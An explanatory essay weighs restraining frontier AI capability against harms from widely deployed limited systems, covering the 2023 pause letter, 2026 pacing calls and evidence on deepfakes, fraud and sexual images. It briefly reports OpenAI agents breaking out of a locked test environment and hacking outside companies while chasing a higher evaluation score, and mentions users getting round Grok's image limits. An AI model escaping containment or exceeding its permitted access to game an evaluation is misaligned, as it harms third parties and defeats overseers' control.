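# Restraining AI capability and the harms of widely used limited AI systems

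## What is being compared, and where did the dispute begin?

For several years researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of some AI companies have argued for slowing the development of more capable artificial intelligence. They worry about catastrophic risk, the chance that future systems will do harm on the scale of a whole society or more, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. More than a billion people already use AI systems that make mistakes, and critics of this position think the resulting bad advice, invented facts and faked images do the greater harm, or at least the harm that anyone can observe.

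The argument is needlessly hard to follow because people on both sides use "AI" for very different systems and "slowing AI" for very different policies, so some terms need defining first.

*Capability* means what an AI system can do when someone uses it well. *Deployment* means making a system available for use. A system's capability often doesn't match how widely it is deployed. A company can finish a very capable model and not release it, while a much weaker one is on every phone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from capability to use into capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. In this scheme, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) is a capability, a code editor built around the model is a product, and people who use AI to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters.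 Harm can arise at any of these steps, and a rule aimed at one may not affect the others.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, released or not. A *limited system* is one in wide use that falls well short of the feared future systems and often makes mistakes. What counts as limited changes quickly, as GPT-4 shows. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released it in March 2023, and soon afterwards Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, described it as the model people thought most powerful. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, have since matched it on modest hardware. The same had already happened to its predecessor, GPT-3. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a four-gigabyte model in GPT-3's class could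 run on a 2020 MacBook Air.

So anyone who in early 2023 feared systems stronger than GPT-4 was afraid, in part, of what now counts as limited AI.

### The pause letter and its critics

The case for slowing down AI is a little older than the public dispute about it. In December 2022 Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea without much thought. She observed that they were willing to try to design a safe superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Grace counted three things as slowing down: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She did not think this was radical, since societies have held back other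 technologies, such as nuclear energy and human cloning, out of caution or for ethical reasons.

Three months later, a version of the idea appeared in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter drew more than 2,000 signatures in a few days and has since passed 31,000.

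The letter gave everyday harm as a reason to pause, as well as the risk of losing control of civilisation, which is what people remember it for. The first of its four questions is "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outsiders would audit. They also wanted research to turn towards making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy, and they asked for watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic. They did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4, and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the AI it already had.

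A pause on training GPT-4's successors would not by itself have addressed propaganda written with GPT-4. Any help would have had to come from the redirected research and the new rules, which do not obviously require a pause.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the letter although he did not share its most dramatic fear. In his essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written the day before the letter's embargo ended, he said he still did not think language models had much to do with superintelligence. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do most of what people can.) His near-term worry was "mediocre AI", meaning AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. Wide deployment, for him, covered both the number of people using a system and the system's access to the world. A start-up called Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate nearly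 any software. Marcus thought power mattered more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access. His example was an idiot with the nuclear codes, who could do great harm without being clever.

Marcus cited a Europol report on how criminals could use language models for fraud and propaganda, and imagined terrorists using such help to set off a nuclear war or deliberately spread pathogens. He said that nobody had any idea how likely this was. If he is right that this is possible at all, even mediocre AI could do enormous harm, and the contrast between weak systems that do small harm and strong systems that do enormous harm does not fully hold.

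He also rejected the demand to rank the risks, writing that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, yet nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on sepsis. This seems right as an answer to people who wanted one worry dropped in favour of another. It works less well where acting on one risk changes the size of the other. If more capable models turn out to make fewer mistakes, holding back capability makes the mistakes continue for longer, and whoever sets that policy has to compare the two risks.

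The sharpest reply came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of ever larger language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way, including the exploitation of workers and taking of data, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products put out, and they wanted it always to be clear when people are encountering synthetic media.

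"None" is an overstatement, since the pause letter calls for liability for AI-caused harm, and Gebru and colleagues said they agreed with its request for watermarking. Their better argument was that companies were making decisions about AI development for profit, and that regulation should shape those decisions. They rejected the idea that the course of development is fixed and the public can choose only its speed. Mitchell also made a more practical complaint, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. A limit on capability needs some measure of capability, which a product name does not provide.

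Kapoor and Narayanan made the most detailed case. They agreed that misinformation, lost work and safety were among the main risks, but argued in AI Snake Oil that the signatories had picked the speculative version of each. On misinformation, the signatories warned of malicious campaigns run by machine. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the hard part of such a campaign had always been distributing false text, not producing it. They thought the real problem was careless use by people who trust automated answers too much. Their example was the technology site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

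From this they concluded that pausing new development would do nothing to redress harm from models already deployed. They also concluded that containment, which might suit nuclear weapons, would fail for a technology that was cheap, getting cheaper and small enough to run on a laptop. They preferred the ordinary tools of product safety and consumer protection, applied separately to search engines, medical software and so on. 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises a later statement of their view, that the benefits and risks of AI both arise at deployment and not at development.

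That claim has held up only in part. It accurately describes harms like the CNET case. But in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Nobody had released anything to the public. An internal test could, and perhaps should, count as a kind of deployment, but then rules about consumer products will not cover all deployment.

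### From pausing to pacing

In 2023 the call to slow down AI came from academics and outsiders, but by the summer of 2026 it was coming from senior people at the leading companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this change. On 7 April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-out, in which its agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

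Later that month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. They did not yet ask for pacing itself. They feared that AI that automates AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and they said that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone. Fortune (2026) fairly called the wording careful and slightly vague, which may also explain how so many people from rival firms could sign it. The camps in the dispute overlapped. One signatory was Laura Weidinger of Google, whose survey of the risks of language models Kapoor and Narayanan had recommended to their readers in 2023.

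In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring (getting AI systems to act as intended, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve capabilities. In June he had asked mainly for mandatory testing and for a government able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He now wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the OpenAI incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents that were no better behaved.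 His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by agreements among democracies and then worldwide.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

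In 2022, Grace had come across a similar argument on a list of reasons against slowing down. It held that safety work goes best just before dangerous systems arrive, so developers should get as near to them as possible and then stop. Amodei in effect judges that developers are now near enough. But nobody knows how near is near enough, and a developer who waits until the models are worth studying has less time left to study them.

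Amodei wants the time mainly for alignment research, though he adds that it would give the public longer to deliberate about how AI is used. The 2023 signatories also wanted safety work, through shared protocols, but they asked for research to make existing systems more accurate as well. When Amodei lists the risks of AI at the start of the essay, he names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Propaganda and untruth, the first worry in 2023, appear in neither that list nor the employees' statement. Over three years, the case for restraint has become more specific and moved further from the harms that Marcus, Gebru and Kapoor wrote about.

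Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk backed the September call. Others distrusted its source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. In November Amodei set out principles for legislation and distinguished pacing AI development from pausing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get there first and because the benefits are large. This is in slight tension with Anthropic's request in June for a pause mechanism, though a company can want the ability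 to pause without wanting to use it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Four policies, of which the usual question compares two

Since capability and deployment are separate, a government can restrain either, both or neither, and each combination has had its supporters.

1. **Restrain capability, leave deployment mostly alone.** This is the core of the 2023 pause letter: train nothing stronger than GPT-4 for now, and go on using GPT-4. Amodei's pacing is a milder form.
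2. **Restrain deployment, leave capability alone.** Kapoor and Narayanan's product-safety approach belongs here. So, in a different spirit, do some actions of the US government in 2026. Fortune reported that two Anthropic models were suspended for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials were worried about what the models could do, not about how often they were wrong.
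3. **Restrain both.** Marcus signed the call for a pause and wanted action on the unreliable systems already in use.
4. **Restrain neither.** Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, attributes to President Trump the view that AI needs no regulation. The release restrictions just mentioned came from Trump's own administration, so practice and position differ.

Few people fit their category exactly. The pause letter's signatories also wanted liability rules and watermarks, and Amodei wants risk assessments for models on the market.

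The question of whether it is worse to restrain AI capability or to press on covers only two policies: slowing frontier development while limited systems stay in wide use, and slowing nothing. That is a real choice, but it leaves out rules on deployment, which could reduce everyday harm at either speed. If those rules work well, much of the supposed conflict between worries about frontier AI and worries about limited systems goes away. The speed of frontier development matters more if the rules work badly.

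The narrower comparison depends on several things that people on both sides tend to assume. One is how much damage false and synthetic content does now, as opposed to how much of it there is. Another is whether more capable models hallucinate less (present fewer false statements as fact), and whether they help deceivers more than the people being deceived. A slowdown would prolong the harm from worse models if better ones are mainly more accurate, but it would prevent some harm if they are mainly better tools for fraud. It is also unclear how far a slowdown at the frontier would affect the systems in daily use, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. The comparison also depends on the probability of catastrophe under fast development, how much an extra year or two would reduce it, and what people alive today would lose by waiting for the benefits. Even someone who had all those figures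 would have to decide how many frequent, moderate harms are worth accepting to make a very large and uncertain one less likely.

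## How much harm does false and synthetic content made with AI do now?

Most of the numbers people quote about false AI content measure its volume or reach, such as videos made, songs uploaded, ads broadcast or views. These numbers are easy to find and usually large, but estimating harm from them is much harder. A false video ordinarily does harm only if people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those who believe it then do something they would not otherwise have done, such as sending money to a fraudster.

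A lot of AI content is not false or misleading. *Synthetic content* means text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, whether or not it misleads anyone. *Misinformation* is false or misleading information, and it counts as *disinformation* if the people spreading it know that it is false. An obvious AI cartoon is synthetic content but usually not misinformation.

Only some of the people who see a fake believe it, and only some of those act on it. In a hypothetical case where a million people see a fake investment ad, one in twenty believes it, and one in a hundred believers pays, 500 people lose money. Doubling the number of fake ads would not necessarily double the number of victims. People have limited screen time, so new fakes partly displace old ones, and people who have seen many fakes may become warier.

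Counts can also understate harm, because a false claim can do damage by reaching just one powerful person. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from long before generative AI. In 2000 very few South Africans had heard of a molecular biologist's theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy as a result, with disastrous effects. The paper also cites a December 2025 news report that an AI video about a fabricated coup in France had fooled an African leader into contacting Emmanuel Macron.

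Some fakes do harm even if nobody believes them. If boys at a school pass round a fake nude picture of a classmate, she suffers whether or not anyone thinks it is real. Making and sharing a fake sexual image is already most of the harm, so the number of such images is a much better guide to harm than the number of political fakes, whose effects depend on who believed them and what those people did next.

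### What happened to 112 fakes in Britain

In October 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and the University of Westminster published one of the few studies that try to follow individual pieces of false AI content along the whole chain. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 fact checks that Full Fact had published between January 2025 and March 2026, each about something AI may have helped to make. The items had drawn tens of millions of views in total. Of these items, 71 involved politics, and 58 misrepresented what a prominent politician had said or done. A common format was an imitation of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing an unpopular charge or fine that did not exist.

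The researchers counted an item as having "substantive potential" for harm if it met five conditions. It had to be substantively false, not just wrong in some detail, and acting on it had to have significant consequences. Enough people had to believe it for those consequences to follow, and the believers had to have the means and motive to act. Earlier research also had to have found similar claims doing similar damage.

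Forty-six of the 112 items passed, or 41%. The other 66 had little or no potential for any specific harm, for these reasons:

| Why the item had little or no potential | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | An AI image of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in US custody, at a time when he really was in US custody |
| Nothing of consequence would follow from it | 19 | A supercar that supposedly came through the Los Angeles fires intact |
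| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage at sea, which drew 1.8 million views and overwhelming scepticism |
| The believers had no means or motive to act | 6 | A video of Hurricane Melissa that mostly convinced people outside the storm's path |

The largest group of items failed the question about belief, even when many people saw them. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for harm. The researchers note that the count of six in the last row is probably too low, because they asked the questions in order and stopped at the first one an item failed.

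Among the 46 items that passed, they found 78 potential consequences (one item can have several) in eight fields:

- **Social unrest and vigilante violence.** Two items qualified. One was a fake image of masked men carrying axes in a Birmingham hospital, which Elon Musk shared and which drew more than 1.7 million views.
- **Abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or way of life.** After the Bondi Beach shooting of December 2025, a fake image appeared to show a wounded survivor, Arsen Ostrovsky, having stage blood put on his face. Antisemitic abuse and threats followed in the replies.
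- **Financial loss through scams.** A fake news article used the name of Martin Lewis, a well-known British financial adviser, to steer his followers to a cryptocurrency platform.
- **Damage to health.** A deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person) of a public health expert promoted menopause supplements.
- **Loss of trust in the police and courts.** Three items qualified, including images of officers kneeling to a group of Muslims.
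- **Attitudes to climate policy.** One item falsely announced a limit of two flights a year per person.
- **Susceptibility to conspiracy theories.** Eleven items fed theories about government control of private life.
- **Broader political and social attitudes.** The Starmer imitations belong mainly here.

The scam and the supplements, the items that could do damage most directly, are single cases. Half of the 78 potential consequences would affect a large part of society, mostly through slow changes in attitude. Evidence is scarcest for these changes, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies of how media change attitudes are rare and difficult. They use "potential" to mean that the conditions for harm were present, and say that proving harm would take further research. In Ostrovsky's case, they found no evidence of a lasting effect on his health.

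The sample has other limits. AI's involvement was certain in only 33 of the 112 cases and "almost certain" in another 13. The fact-checkers used weaker wording for the rest, and some of the supposed AI voices may belong to human impressionists. In 68 cases the fact-checkers relied on visible or audible glitches, so they may have missed the most polished fakes. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison tested the method in 2025 and pointed out that judgements about belief and motive are hard to make consistently. Because of this difficulty, Cunliffe-Jones, who developed the method, and his colleagues had reviewers check their findings.

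The share of all false AI content that is dangerous is probably lower than 41%, because fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading widely or could hurt people. But the sample underrepresents some of the worst material. It contains no sexual deepfakes and hardly any fraud, much of which takes place in private messages that fact-checkers never see.

The researchers also didn't ask the same questions about a matched set of human-made fakes, so we can't tell how much of the harm AI added. The share of Full Fact's checks that involved confirmed or suspected AI rose from 8% to 24% in a year. That might mean there is more falsehood in total, or that people who used to make fakes by other methods have switched to AI.

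### Elections

People first expected AI fakes to do great damage in elections, and researchers have now had two large rounds of elections to study.

Voice cloning and image generation were already cheap in 2024, when many countries held elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London searched for viral AI fakes around that year's British, French and European Parliament elections. They found 27, and no evidence that any had changed a result. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined a list of cases from around the world compiled by *WIRED* magazine, and found that 39 involved no attempt to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI presenters so that the government could not punish a real one. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that someone could have made much the same content as the deceptive half cheaply without AI, by hiring an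 impersonator or putting a false caption on old footage. As in their 2023 criticism of the pause letter, they argued that the spread of fakes depends on demand, not on how hard they are to produce, because people share false material that suits what they already think.

That argument is strong for the 78 cases, but *WIRED* could list only what journalists had noticed, and they may never hear a recording that circulates in private chat groups. A human impressionist could also replace one deepfake more easily than ten thousand.

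Campaigns and groups spent far more on AI-made political ads before the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such ads by May. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published in early September, put the count at 164, with spending of just under $80 million. Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, gives the group's last figures before the vote as 289 ads and more than $187 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. The researchers searched for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and looked for visual signs of AI, so they were sure to miss some ads. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign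 videos carried no disclosure.

Republican candidates and their allies paid for 82% of the AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms and accounted for about 90% of the spending on them. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives 90% as the share of ads rather than of spending. The $187 million spent on AI-generated ads was less than 3% of spending on all political ads, which had passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

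Some of the ads were plainly caricature. One, which carried a disclaimer, showed Jessica Bichler, a yoga teacher running for North Carolina's state senate, twisted like a pretzel. She beat the Republican incumbent 53% to 47%. Other ads were realistic. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Texas, appears to talk into the camera about radicalised white men, though he never filmed it. According to PolitiFact, an outside group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI ads mocking him within several days. Talarico won his race after becoming one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year.

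News organisations drew the obvious conclusion that AI-generated political ads had not swayed voters. Javaid (2026) stated it in the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) is only slightly more cautious. Wright inferred from the Democratic sweep that the ads had not resonated.

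This inference is weaker than it looks, because the party that bought most of the ads did very badly that year, and nobody knows whether it would have done better or worse without them. An ad can win a few thousand votes for a candidate who still loses. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads, preferably at random. Still, there is good reason to expect a small effect. In a 2017 review of 49 field experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that contact from campaigns in US general elections changed hardly anyone's choice of candidate. An AI ad would have to be far more persuasive than an ordinary one to be an exception. Experiments have found that chatbots can shift people's opinions through conversation, which a broadcast ad doesn't allow.

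Few voters consulted chatbots about the election. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had, and most of the political questions people ask chatbots are factual ones, such as when the election is.

Foreign governments have also tried to spread false content made with AI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI detected and stopped in the autumn. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them, so the operation exposed the public to false content, which many such efforts never manage to do. There is no estimate of how many people read the stories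 or believed them.

Two years of evidence show no sign that AI fakes decided an election. Spending on AI ads rose more than three-thousandfold with no visible change in what voters did, which is a reason to be careful about using the amount of content as a measure of harm. However, this result applies only to the ads of 2026. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try, and adds that data AI companies gathered in this campaign will help future ads reach very narrow audiences.

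### Fraud, sexual images and floods of content

Outside politics the damage is often more direct, and in places someone has counted it.

Fraud should be the easiest of these harms to measure, because police and regulators have counted losses from it for years. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite official British estimates that each year online scams and cyber-enabled fraud cost the economy around £14.7 billion and individuals lose nearly £1.3 billion to payment fraud and scams. These totals cover all such fraud, not just fraud that uses AI, and most of the methods are older than generative AI.

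The FBI has come closer to isolating AI's part. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center's report for 2025 separated out the complaints that involved AI. There were about 22,000 of them, with losses of nearly $900 million, or roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime.

The true amount could be higher or lower than that figure. Victims often cannot tell that a voice or photograph was synthetic, and many never report the fraud. But a complaint can also involve AI without AI having caused the loss. A swindler can sell shares in an imaginary AI company without using AI, and one who writes messages with a chatbot might have done nearly as well with a template. No official statistic measures the harm that AI adds, which is the money people would have kept without it.

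In some cases the added harm is fairly clear. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call with senior colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The criminals probably could not have staged that call with actors. The consultancy Deloitte has forecast that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. This figure is a projection from assumed growth rates, though people often quote it as a measurement.

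The largest known episode involving sexual images made with AI began on the social network X at the end of December 2025. Users found that Grok, the chatbot built into X by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs to undress the people in them. Anyone could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under the picture.

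The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. *The New York Times* made a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The estimates differ largely because they cover different periods and define "sexualised" differently. The campaign group's definition included swimwear.

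Both numbers count images, not victims. Some images will have shown the same woman many times, some an imaginary person, and some the user who asked for the picture. The campaigners did not look at the requests, so they could not estimate how many images showed people who had not consented. If only one image in ten did, that would still be between 180,000 and 300,000 images in less than two weeks, and each would have harmed the person it showed even if nobody believed it was real.

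UNICEF, working with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, surveyed children in 11 countries. In early 2026 it estimated that someone had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in those countries into sexual deepfakes within the previous year. The estimate may well be low, because many children never learn that such a picture exists and others may be unwilling to disclose it.

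The harm in the Grok episode grew because of a decision about deployment, and holding back frontier models would not have helped the women affected. Software that undresses people in photographs had existed for years, but a large company made it free and effortless to use and attached it to a network the victims were already on. In January, after an outcry and government action in several countries, X limited image generation to paying subscribers and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Whatever protection these limits gave also came from decisions about deployment, though reporters kept finding ways around them.

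**Low-quality content.** Much synthetic content is merely bad. People worry that this "slop" buries better work and takes money from those who make it. Music has unusually good figures because the streaming service Deezer scans uploads. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. Those tracks account for only 1–3% of listening.

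Even this overstates how much people want to hear AI tracks. In 2025 up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, meaning that someone had set machines to play them to collect royalties. If the proportion is still similar, real people listening to AI tracks account for less than half of one per cent of all streams. The fraud does some harm without deceiving any listener, because services typically pay musicians out of a shared pool, and each undetected false stream takes a little from everyone else.

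Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low listening figures for those tracks partly reflect its own policy. Exposure can be much higher elsewhere. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that more than 20% of the videos YouTube showed to new users were AI slop. The two companies receive similarly large amounts of AI content but handle it very differently, which suggests that how much people see depends at least as much on the platform as on the generators.

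### Are the fears overblown?

Some researchers think the evidence does not justify the current alarm about AI and misinformation. *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argues that AI makes false content more plentiful, but that there was already far more of it than anyone could read, and a small minority of people with strong prior views consume most of it. It also argues that AI makes false content look better, but that crude fakes already worked well enough because their audience did not examine them closely. It accepts that AI can tailor a message to each reader, but argues that the evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive was thin, and that a tailored message still has to reach its reader.

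A year later, Ceren Budak and colleagues made a related argument in *Nature* about online misinformation in general. They argued that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and heavily concentrated in a fringe that seeks it out, and that commentators often blame social media for things that have deeper causes. In a comment in the same journal, published at the same time, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people might think. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues take a position between these two. They think particular falsehoods do harm in particular circumstances, and they use their 46 and 66 items to try to distinguish those falsehoods from the rest. They note that scholars' views of newspapers, film and radio changed in much the same way. After the First World War scholars believed the effects were powerful, in the 1940s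 they believed they were weak, and from the 1970s they came to think the effects depended more on circumstances.

Events since 2023 have mostly supported the sceptics' view of elections. Their arguments do not apply to fraud or sexual images, and were not meant to. A fraudster needs only a few victims, so a scam can do harm even if most people ignore the message.

The more serious challenge to the sceptics is the argument that fakes damage trust even when people see through them, because people learn to expect fakes. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) sets out a version from the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara, who calls it the "Generative AI Paradox". As fakes become common and hard to tell from real recordings, checking an item takes far more work than faking one, and at some point it becomes rational to discount all digital evidence, including genuine footage. A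 corrupt official could then dismiss a real recording as AI, and witnesses to a real atrocity might find that nobody believes their video.

Worries about lost trust are now widespread. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts said that voters might start doubting what is real. Experts who spoke to CNA after the midterms thought the real harm was deeper divisions and lost trust, and Bode and Groome report that US election officials regard trust as their most valuable asset. Ordinary people also find it hard to check whether content is real. In tests at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but Ahmed reports that most of them could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, sometimes even when they had made the item themselves.

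However, no one has measured the outcome Ferrara predicts. The prediction also depends on people judging evidence mainly by how it looks. Anyone has been able to forge a written sentence for thousands of years, and readers cope by asking who published it. They could come to treat video the same way. A stranger's phone footage would then count for less than it does now, which would be a loss, but a much smaller one than if people discounted everything.

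The closest experimental tests of the idea give mixed results. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones reported less trust in news on social media. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can escape a true scandal by calling the story fake. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, the tactic won back some support when people read about the scandal in text, but had no clear effect when they saw it on video. Both studies are old for a subject that moves this fast and should be repeated with current fakes.

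A slow effect is also very hard to see while it is happening. One of the best studies of long-term media influence, by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof, relied on decades of data and an unusual boycott. People in Liverpool began to boycott *The Sun*, a newspaper hostile to the European Union, after its false reporting of the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster, and attitudes to the EU there became friendlier than in comparable places. If AI fakes are wearing down trust at a similar pace, firm evidence is unlikely within three or four years, so its absence so far is only weak reassurance.

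Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found in 2024 that alarming messages about disinformation can themselves make people less satisfied with democracy and more willing to restrict speech. Labels may have a similar side effect. Loth and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which telling readers that AI had written something generally lowered their trust in it, regardless of its quality. Some of any loss of trust would then come from the warnings, and researchers have no agreed way to separate the effect of AI fakes on trust from the effect of several years of headlines about them.

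The evidence is therefore strongest for harms that reach particular people directly, and weakest for the diffuse ones that dominate public discussion:

| Harm | Measured size | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of voters | At least 289 AI ads and $187 million in the 2026 US midterms; no known election that fakes decided | Good on spending, though an undercount; weak on effects, which observers inferred from results |
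| Unrest and targeted abuse | Two items with potential to set off unrest, and one with potential to have directly triggered sustained abuse, among the 112 that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied | Plausible mechanism and real cases of abuse; no measured total |
| Fraud | Nearly $900 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025, about 4% of all reported internet crime losses | Fair; the losses are real, but how much AI added to them is unknown |
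| False health advice in fakes | No total; individual cases such as the menopause supplements | Weak |
| Sexual deepfakes | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised Grok images in 9 to 11 days; at least 1.2 million children affected in 11 countries in a year | Good on the number of images; poor on consent and the number of adult victims |
| Floods of low-quality content | Nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day on Deezer, for 1–3% of listening | Good for one music service; patchy elsewhere |
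| Loss of trust | No agreed figure | A few experiments with mixed results; no long-term measurement |

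## Do more capable systems make fewer harmful mistakes?

Some AI harm needs no deceiver. Someone asks a chatbot about a rash, a tenancy law or yesterday's news, wants a good answer and gets a bad one. You would expect more capable models to fail like this less often, and mostly they do. But that does not settle whether they do less harm, because the total depends on four numbers and the error rate is only one of them:

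harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors relied on × damage per error relied on

As with fakes, a wrong answer usually does little damage if nobody acts on it. The equation is true by definition, but it shows how harm can grow even as errors become rarer.

In a hypothetical example, people ask a chatbot a million medical questions a year, and 10% of the answers are wrong. They act on one in five of the wrong answers, at an average cost of £50 each time, so 20,000 mistakes cost them £1 million. A better model then halves the error rate to 5%. Because it is more accurate, people ask it three million questions a year, check its answers less, and act on 30% of the wrong ones. This leads to 45,000 mistakes costing £2.25 million. The error rate would have had to fall to about 2.2% to keep the total at £1 million.

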